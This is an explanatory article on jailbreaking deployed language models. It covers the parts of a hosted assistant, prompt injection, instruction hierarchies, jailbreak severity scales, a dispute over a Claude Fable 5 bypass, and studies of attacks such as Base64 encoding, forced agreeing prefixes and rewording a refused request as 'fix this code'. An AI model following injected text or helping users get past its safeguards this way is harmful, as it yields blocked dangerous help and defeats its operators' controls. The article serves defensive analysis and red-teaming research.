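# Jailbreaking deployed language models: from single prompts to persistent compromise of hosting systems

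## The parts of a deployed language model and its safeguards

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, and many other companies rent them to build chatbots and assistants. Nearly everyone who deploys a model wants to prevent some uses of it, such as getting help with a nerve agent or viewing another customer's order history. The safeguards against such misuse are the model's own training, the filters around it, the controls on who may use it, and the monitoring of what users do. A jailbreak is an input, sent through a permitted channel, that makes a deployed model do what its safeguards are meant to block.

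Jailbreaking a chatbot means getting it to write or do something it should have declined. This is quite different from breaking into the server behind the chatbot or stealing the credential its use is billed to, though the word "hacked" covers all of these. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of the parts of the system between a customer's question and the reply.

### The example assistant

Suppose a company that sells bicycles online wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. It rents a model from a model provider instead of training one, and accesses it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, mentions this kind of product, a customer service chatbot for an online shop.

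The company's engineers add several parts around the rented model. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text, they tell the model to stick to orders and repairs and to promise no refund above £200. A document store holds the returns policy, the suppliers' manuals and customers' product reviews. A memory keeps short notes on past users, which the model wrote at the end of earlier chats. An email tool sends messages from the support address. A gateway program receives each request from the website before it reaches the other parts. It holds the API key, a secret string that the provider accepts as proof that a request comes from the company's account. We call the whole arrangement the example assistant.

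An API key is a credential, which is anything a computer accepts as proof of identity, such as a password or a login token. The provider's computers cannot distinguish the company from a thief who has copied its key.

### One question, from the website to the log

A customer writes that a new bicycle arrived with a bent wheel. They ask for a refund and an emailed returns label.

The message reaches the gateway first. Ordinary code there, controlled by the company, checks that the customer has logged in, counts the account's recent requests, and attaches the API key to each request it forwards to the provider. The customer controls only the wording of the message. The key should not be in the text that the model reads, since a model can repeat anything it reads.

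The next part is a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers, and its survey of their practice, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), describes two common ways to build a classifier. A developer can ask a general language model whether a text is harmful. This takes little work to set up, but it uses computing time on every message, and an attacker can get round it by splitting a bad request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Or the developer can train a model for the job, as Google did with ShieldGemma and Meta with Llama Guard, which takes longer to build but needs less computing time to run. Both kinds need a threshold for blocking, and a strict threshold leads the classifier to block innocent customers.

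In the example assistant, the company runs this input classifier, and the provider screens the request again when it arrives. The company's classifier checks only the customer's message, not the documents and notes that the next step adds.

That step assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads when producing a reply. The company's code takes the system prompt, adds the notes from memory, retrieves the returns policy and two reviews of the same wheel from the document store, and puts the customer's message at the end. The application, not the model, labels each piece with its source. In OpenAI's scheme, these labels are called roles: system for messages from OpenAI itself, developer for the company that builds the application, user for the customer, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool for the output of other programs. The bicycle company's system prompt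 is therefore a developer message in this scheme.

More parties write to the model's input than to any other part of the system. The company wrote the system prompt, the customer wrote the question, and an outsider, such as a reviewer who may never have used the assistant, wrote part of the search results. The provider may also insert system messages that the company never sees. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant replies that the model never produced. Someone who steals the company's API key can do the same, and can also leave out the company's system prompt.

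The assembled text goes to the provider's inference server, the software that loads the model's weights onto specialised chips and runs the model. The server converts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the reply token by token. The provider controls the server and the weights. Here the weights are closed, meaning they stay on the provider's machines. If the company had chosen a model with open weights, which anyone may download, it could run the inference server itself and would then be responsible for protecting it.

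An attacker's options depend on how much access they have to the model. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of 272 studies of attacks and defences, call access black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box when the attacker has the model's parameters, architecture and gradients (the quantities that show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output). Gray-box access is black-box access plus a few extra signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to candidate words. The customer and the company both have black-box access. Anyone who downloads open weights has white-box access and can retrain the model or edit its weights directly, without having to find a clever prompt.

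Such a person would be trying to remove the effect of safety training. A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good replies and on ratings from people or other AI systems, until it answers harmful requests with a refusal, a reply that declines to help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Stronger safety training produces models that refuse ordinary medical questions.

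The provider's output classifier checks the reply to the customer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. Some providers also use probes, which are very simple classifiers that examine the model's internal calculations instead of its words. Probes need little computing power, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model. When a classifier or probe flags an exchange, the provider can withhold the reply, end the session or pass the case to a human reviewer.

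This reply, which contains a tool call and a paragraph about returns, passes. The model can only write text that names the email tool, an address and a message; the company's code determines what happens to that text. If the code sends the email, it adds the result to the context window as a tool message and the model runs again. This cycle repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may be irreversible, so this is a good place for checks in code. The company might allow mail only to the address on the customer's account, or require an employee to approve anything unusual.

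Finally, the company and the provider each log what passes through their systems. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, advises developers to consider storing the model's full input and output, along with its tool and API calls. Attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right, so failed calls may reveal an attack early. However, a complete log reduces customers' privacy because it records everything they said.

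In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately attack the system and try to defeat its safeguards, so that the developer learns of weaknesses before real attackers do. This should happen before launch and ideally afterwards too. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the tests are more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

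### Learned rules and enforced rules

The gateway and the model both apply rules, and they do so in very different ways.

When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the program's account has permission, regardless of how the request is phrased. Databases are a closer parallel to language models. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms and got the database to run them, an attack called SQL injection. The fix was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

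Language models have no equivalent. The system prompt, the returns policy, the stranger's review and the customer's question all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. David C writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Markers show where each message starts and who sent it, but they are also tokens in that sequence, and how the model responds to them depends on its training.

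The rule that developers try to teach is easy enough to write down. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, rank the roles system, developer, user, tool, from highest to lowest. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible replies, and go down the ranking. If *C*ᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some reply lies in both sets, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

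A lower role gets what it asks for only if the request is compatible with everything above it. A customer of the bicycle shop who asks for an answer in French gets one, because the model can reply in French without promising a refund above £200. If the customer demands a promise of £500, the model should ignore the demand, because no permitted reply contains that promise. Tool output ranks last here, and OpenAI goes further, giving tool output and quoted text no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. OpenAI published a reorganised version of its specification in October 2026 but kept the ranking. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

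The model doesn't compute that formula. Training rewards it for replies that agree with the formula, but this doesn't guarantee that it will follow the formula in new cases. Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, against a second language model that kept generating new conflicting instructions. When people then attacked the trained model, adapting as they went, it kept to the higher-ranking instruction in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8%. That is a large gain, but the attacker still succeeds in nearly 12% of cases, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for file permissions in an operating system.

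Could the separation go into the model's design instead? *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one attempt, on an open-weights model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers add a second list that depends only on where the token came from:

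*E*(*x*ₜ) = *E*_token(*x*ₜ) + *E*_segment(*h*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *h*ₜ is the rank of the message that contains it. Every word of the stranger's review would then carry a mark of low rank, not just the markers at either end. This makes the boundary much harder for the model to lose track of. But ordinary code does only the labelling. Training must still teach the model to act on the label, so the result is a clearer signal and not an enforced permission.

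This gap allows prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. David C thinks developers may well never close it the way they closed the one in databases, and compares the model to a deputy whom anyone can confuse. The practical advice that follows is to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can also use all of its tools, and to put the most important limits in code outside the model. For the example assistant, the £200 limit should be in the payment software as well as the system prompt.

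Code can also have flaws. The worst allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run their own commands on someone else's machine. An attacker who can do this on the gateway can read the API key from memory without having to manipulate the model. But engineers can usually fix such a flaw permanently once they find it, because it is in a specific part of a program, whereas a model's tendency to sometimes obey the wrong text has no single location they can repair.

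What an attacker gains depends on which layer they control:

| Layer | Who normally controls it | What an attacker in control could change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | User | What the model reads in one conversation |
| Document store | Company, though outsiders write some of the text | What the model reads whenever a search finds the altered document, for any customer |
| Memory | Company, though the notes come from users' chats | What the model reads in later conversations |
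| System prompt | Company | The standing instructions for every customer, but not the provider's safeguards |
| Gateway and API key | Company | Who gets in and what reaches the provider; with the key alone, requests of any kind at the company's expense |
| Classifiers | Company and provider | Which inputs and replies pass |
| Inference server and weights | Provider, or the company if it runs open weights itself | Every reply, and the safety training itself |
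| Email tool | Company | What leaves the support address, and who receives it |
| Logs | Company and provider | The evidence of everything above |

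## What counts as a jailbreak and how severity is judged

People use the word "jailbreak" for harmless pranks as well as for attacks that alarm governments. The earlier definition has three conditions: the developer or operator meant to block the behaviour, the input came through a permitted channel, and the safeguard was running when it failed. All three hold if a customer's message in the bicycle company's chat box gets the assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent, but many other cases meet only some of them.

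### Hard cases for the definition

Users often get a chatbot to print its system prompt and then say they have jailbroken it. Anthropic's July 2026 notes on its safeguards put this out of scope. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models and does not try to stop users from extracting them, so the first condition fails. But an operator may want secrecy where the provider does not. Suppose the bicycle company's system prompt includes the lowest price it will accept for a display bike and tells the model never to reveal it. A customer who coaxes the price out has jailbroken the example assistant, even though the provider would not care. You can't tell from a transcript alone whether something was a jailbreak, because that depends on what somebody had decided to block.

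The first condition is harder to apply to security work because most of it is dual use, meaning both attackers and defenders need it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply through its computers, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes breaking into a system to test it and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do both every day, but Anthropic blocks these requests until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws.

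A programmer might ask Fable 5 to look for security flaws in some code, get a refusal, and ask it to fix the code instead. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the programmer learns much the same thing. The classifier blocked the first request, which suggests that the second is a jailbreak, but if the flaws were easy to find, Anthropic had no particular wish to withhold the answer. "Meant to block" can refer to the behaviour a developer considers dangerous or to the larger set of requests the developer has set its classifier to block. The simplest approach is to count a bypass of either as a jailbreak and let the difference affect its severity.

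Open weights test the other two conditions. Someone who downloads a model can train it further until it no longer refuses anything. OpenAI did this to its own open-weights model, gpt-oss, to estimate the risks of releasing it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking puzzles, trying to make it as capable as possible at both. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

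The researchers removed the model's refusal training by changing its weights, rather than getting past it with an input, so this was not a jailbreak. The distinction matters in practice because a provider can respond to a jailbreak of a closed model by updating its classifiers for everyone at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that nobody can centrally patch an open-weights model. A prompt that got past the safety training in an unmodified copy of gpt-oss would still be a jailbreak.

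The third condition also rules out cases where a developer has deliberately left a safeguard off. Anthropic offers a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, to selected security organisations. These organisations may get answers from Mythos 5 that Fable 5 would refuse, without having bypassed a safeguard.

### The safety margin and the three grades

Requests range from obviously harmless to obviously dangerous, and a classifier has to separate those it blocks from those it allows. One can picture it scoring each request for how dangerous it looks and blocking everything above a threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes setting the threshold below the point where real danger begins. If the threshold were exactly at that point, dangerous requests that the classifier scored slightly too low could get through. The requests between the threshold and the danger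 point make up the safety margin. They are probably benign, but the classifier is deliberately set to block them.

Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy users, and it did. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives a small example. Its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, and the classifier redirected the request to an older model. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, complains of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while software flaws accumulate worldwide.

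With a margin in place, jailbreaks differ in how far past the threshold they get. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets an answer to a request in the margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous zone just beyond it, but nothing that the developer considers clearly harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one harmful behaviour. Anthropic rates these as typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker usually needs more than one kind of help. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

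Some writers use "universal" more broadly, for jailbreaks that work across subjects. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days. Users could add it to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex, and get an answer. A technique that works on every cyberattack request but on nothing in biology is universal in the sense used here, but would rank a step lower on CNAS's scale. "Most" is also vague, and testers such as the non-profit FAR.AI replace it with a numerical threshold.

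### The Claude Fable 5 episode

These grades became a matter of government policy in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was safe for general release only if its safeguards stopped users from accessing those abilities. According to Anthropic's figures in CyberScoop, internal and external red teams spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

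Amazon's researchers found something less than that. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report on how to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the next day from sources on both sides. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials tried for hours early on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" it did not specify. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

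Export controls normally restrict what a company may sell or send abroad. This directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. According to CNAS, no government had used such powers against an AI model before.

Anthropic gave Moussouris the Amazon report, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes her summary of it. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked three Anthropic models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, to check the code for security problems, and Fable 5 declined. The researchers then changed the request to "fix this code" and turned the replies into scripts that test the repairs,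 working by hand in several steps. Such a script usually attempts the attack that the repair should stop, so it can look a lot like an exploit. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The government was worried about the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did should go through the administration first. By that reasoning, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was a way to gain access to Mythos, which is how Axios's sources described Amazon's report. Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company was overconfident and could have avoided the directive if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated.

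Amazon has barely argued its case in public. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks, and that Amazon does not share details of those talks. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm.

Anthropic at first called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had only "verbal evidence", as quoted by CNAS. It replied more fully on 30 June, after reviewing the report with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks. Anthropic had run the same tasks on less capable models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that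 the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had unblocked routine defensive work.

Moussouris went further and argued that there had been nothing to fix. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask and that the model ought to answer them. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. She also wrote on her company's site that defenders should get their access back, because defence improves when they find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter making the same demand. Senator Mark Warner doubted the government's motives, telling CyberScoop that the administration had weakened other export controls while being openly hostile to Anthropic.

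The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had meanwhile got past Fable 5's safeguards in a different way. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card (a developer's published description of a model and its tests), reports that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long sessions in which the model works through a task with tools. This looks more worrying than a reworded request to repair code, because a real intrusion takes many steps. It need not contradict Anthropic's statement on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, since a technique can keep working through a long session and still unblock only a few behaviours. But it is harder to reconcile with the company's view that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. 0DIN, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting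 flaws in AI systems, said that it already had eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Amazon's was reported in the news.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often, because Anthropic widened the safety margin to stop a behaviour it considered harmless.

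The 99% applies to one technique and is weak evidence about the next one. Better evidence came later that month, when FAR.AI tested four companies' leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards held.

### If weaker models can do the same

Anthropic's reply depends on a comparison with other models, and it is easier to assess when written out in steps:

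1. A jailbreak is serious to the extent that it lets attackers do harm that they could not have done without it.
2. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify certain flaws and, once, to demonstrate an exploit.
3. Weaker models that are already available can do both.
4. The technique gets nothing more dangerous than that out of Fable 5.
5. Therefore attackers gain next to nothing from the technique, and the bypass is minor.

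The first premise introduces capability gain, which is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. This is a sensible way to measure harm, because a jailbreak adds little if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Nobody seems to dispute the second premise. Anthropic's test results for the third are strong for the exploit, since its small model managed it too. They are a little weaker for the flaws, because two models can both find a flaw while one needs far more attempts, which matters to an attacker.

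The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's comparison used the flaws in Amazon's report, but an attacker can ask for a fix to any code. Suppose an attacker had pasted in a program with a flaw so subtle that only Mythos could find it. If Fable 5 had repaired it without comment, the attacker could have compared the two versions and located the flaw. Anthropic says it wants to block this kind of high-uplift vulnerability finding. It states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it reports no trial with harder code. So the argument shows that what Amazon's researchers obtained was harmless, but it is less certain that their technique was, and the government had reason to care about the technique.

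Everyone involved already knew that the safeguard could fail, so a single bypass is not a reason to reject the comparison. Anthropic had said at launch that it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt, as Resilient Cyber recounts. No company could offer a model if a single failure justified withdrawing it.

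The critic's stronger argument is that the bypass was easy. Amazon's researchers got past the first refusal by changing the request to a few ordinary words, without weeks of automated search, and a safeguard that fails so easily in one place may fail in others. Anthropic answers that the margin exists for this purpose, and that simple tricks should get through it fairly often without reaching anything dangerous. If the critic is right, people should find similarly simple tricks that unblock seriously harmful behaviour. The 1,000 hours of red-teaming and FAR.AI's July test favour Anthropic, while the UK institute's quick success favours the critic, at least until somebody publishes how harmful the unblocked answers were.

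A further difficulty is who decides what counts as already available. Capability gain is a subtraction:

gain = (what the attacker can do with the jailbroken model) − (the best they can do with any other available tool)

The second term is a maximum, so one permissive model is enough to reduce the gain from jailbreaking all the others. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, reports results on 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weights model broke the testers' rules in 44% of its replies, compared with under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two. A reply can break the rules and still give poor help, so the 44% alone doesn't show that jailbreaking a closed model adds little. For the same reason, the testers recommend that cyber experts judge whether the result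 is dangerous.

The baseline also moves whenever a company releases a better model. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's exploit test were its own, so its earlier releases helped to make the jailbreak of its newest one look minor. Including them is honest because attackers can use those models, but a developer that chooses and runs the comparison has an obvious interest in the result. Gleave, who leads the outside testing group FAR.AI, writes with co-authors in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the labs listen to the group but dispute how severe its findings are and decide on their own when to act. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and assess the risk. This would remove the developer's conflict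 of interest, though Warner's suspicions show that people may not trust the government's judgement either.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

For nearly two decades, software security has had a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10. AI developers had no equivalent in June 2026, when one side called a bypass a national security threat and the other called it minor. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

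The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

The first factor is capability gain. It gets the top score of 4 when the output is at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts. Unreliable output lowers this score. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the skill to pick out the three. Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

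Ease of weaponisation reflects how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A novice could get an expert's exploit from a jailbreak that still scores low here because it takes a lot of patient prompting to work. The last axis, discoverability, reflects how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

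If *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* are the four scores in that order, the rule is:

initial level = CJS-0 if *G* = 0; otherwise the level that corresponds to *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*

final level ≥ initial level

Under the zero-gain rule in the first line, a prompt that gives attackers nothing new scores CJS-0, even if it is widely available online, works on the first try and covers dozens of tasks. The rule turns the argument from weaker models into a procedure and has the same weakness, because the result depends on who sets *G* and what comparison they use. If Anthropic's tests put *G* at zero for Amazon's technique, the other three axes don't affect the score.

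The second line makes the calculated level a minimum, which assessors may raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests several reasons for raising it, including a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon, one that becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness, and a single output that is especially dangerous. The minimum is needed because adding up the axes can hide an extreme value. A secret technique that produces one devastating exploit would score zero for breadth and discoverability, and could have a modest total.

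Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which it rates CJS-4, and a simple SQL injection that anyone could copy from a common tutorial, which it rates CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find it, so Anthropic rates those jailbreaks as more severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. That jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three cases.

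The 2021 versions also show why the floor exists. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth. But Anthropic gives a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as an example of an output serious enough to justify a higher level by itself.

A severity level on this scale therefore needs a date. Capability gain falls as other tools catch up, and discoverability rises as the technique spreads. Publishing a jailbreak can quickly raise its severity level, which researchers have to consider when deciding whether to disclose it.

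On 10 November 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's axes. Because the proposal comes from an industry body, the scale no longer depends on a single company. However, Resilient Cyber had argued that summer that people will distrust any scale that developers maintain for their own models, and that an independent security organisation such as OWASP would be better placed to maintain it. That objection still applies because the Forum is a body of developers.

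### What other scales count

Resilient Cyber's second criticism is that Anthropic's four axes describe the jailbreak technique but not the system it is used on. The same jailbreak does much less damage in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's live servers. The criticism draws on the history of CVSS, whose scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine does. According to research Resilient Cyber cites, organisations that ranked their repairs by score alone did about as well as if they had picked flaws at random. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal bodies on those scores.

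The example assistant falls between the two because it can send email. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale for such assistants that grades the worst action the model took, regardless of the technique used. At level 0, the model did only what the user legitimately asked, or refused the attack. At level 6, it took a chain of increasingly harmful steps, such as sending private data to an outside address and then deleting the sent message. The researchers found that with one defence, the attack success rate on a standard set of tests was zero, but the model still leaked information it should not have accessed. The scale can only grade damage that has already happened, in a test or in reality, whereas Anthropic wants to know how worried to be about a technique nobody has used yet.

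CNAS would also score jailbreaks on four axes, three of which resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out with tools. Anthropic has no equivalent axis. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 became deeper between the first hours and the following days.

0DIN starts from a different concern: how many models a technique affects. Its formula, in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives a score from 0 to 10:

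score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique works on, and *BM* is the share of tested models it works on. *RT* measures how well the technique adapts to different subjects, and *FD* measures how dangerous the resulting answers are. Each runs from 0 to 1, so *BV* and *BM* together determine up to four of the ten points.

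A technique that works on only one of ten models from five vendors scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65, even if that model is the most capable in the world and the technique gets full marks for adaptability and danger. A technique that works on all ten models but gets half marks for adaptability and danger ranks higher, with a score of 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 7.

Anthropic's scale would probably rank them in the opposite order. An attacker gains little from jailbreaking any one model if ten all give the same dangerous answer, whereas the first technique may unlock something unavailable elsewhere. The two organisations have different decisions to make. Anthropic needs to know whether a jailbreak of its own model calls for an emergency response. 0DIN buys techniques from researchers and ranks them against each other, and a technique that works on every model gives every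 vendor something to fix.

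## Hand-written jailbreaks and shared prompt libraries

Writing a jailbreak takes no programming. Early users of ChatGPT wrote theirs in ordinary English, giving the model a character to play or a reason why its rules did not apply, and posted the prompts that worked so others could copy them. Providers have since blocked many of those prompts, but the weaknesses behind them keep appearing in newer models, including some released in 2026.

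### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons jailbreaks work, which researchers still cite. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict. In one of the paper's attacks, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. The model complies because developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions. It then has to continue from that phrase, and people rarely refuse a request right after agreeing to it.

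The researchers tried this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. It worked on 22% of them, but on 6% when they replaced the phrase with a simple greeting. Another attack, which forbids the usual wording of refusals, worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules to encourage apologies. The exact wording therefore matters in the way the explanation predicts.

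Part of the conflict is in the training objective itself. In the method on which GPT-4 is based, the developer adjusts the model to maximise, roughly,

reward − β × (distance from the original model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text),

where the reward reflects people's ratings, and β and γ are positive numbers. The ratings favour safe replies, but the other two terms pull the model back towards what it learned before safety training. Wei and colleagues conclude that making the model bigger won't remove the conflict.

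Their other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model learns to predict text from a much larger and more varied body of material than developers use for safety training. It therefore picks up skills that safety training never covers. GPT-4 could read Base64, a code that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It answered 34% of the harmful requests when the researchers encoded them and asked for encoded replies, compared with 3% in plain English. The attack worked less well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, because it mostly failed to understand the code, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

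These tricks worked much better together. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and for every request at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each model. The researchers counted a reply on the forbidden topic as a success without grading its accuracy, so the figures don't measure how much the replies would help an attacker.

They also had no access to the training of either model, so they could test their explanation only from outside. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood.

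A newer test provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weights models, with three well-known tricks: a comparison presented as teaching material, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own output. The comparison alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and all three together had 71.4%. They argue that safety training had covered each trick but not the combination. However, they used only 70 prompts, and the two rates correspond to one and five of seven harm categories. The rate was still 71.4% without the persona.

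### The first words of a reply

The attack that dictates a reply's opening phrase also benefits from the fact that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open-weights models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained versions. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began 96% of its replies with one of two stock refusals.

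The researchers then took the original Llama, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers 69% of the time. When they began its reply with a few words of refusal and let it continue, that rate fell to 2%. The model could complete a refusal because its ordinary training text contained enough of them. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its replies.

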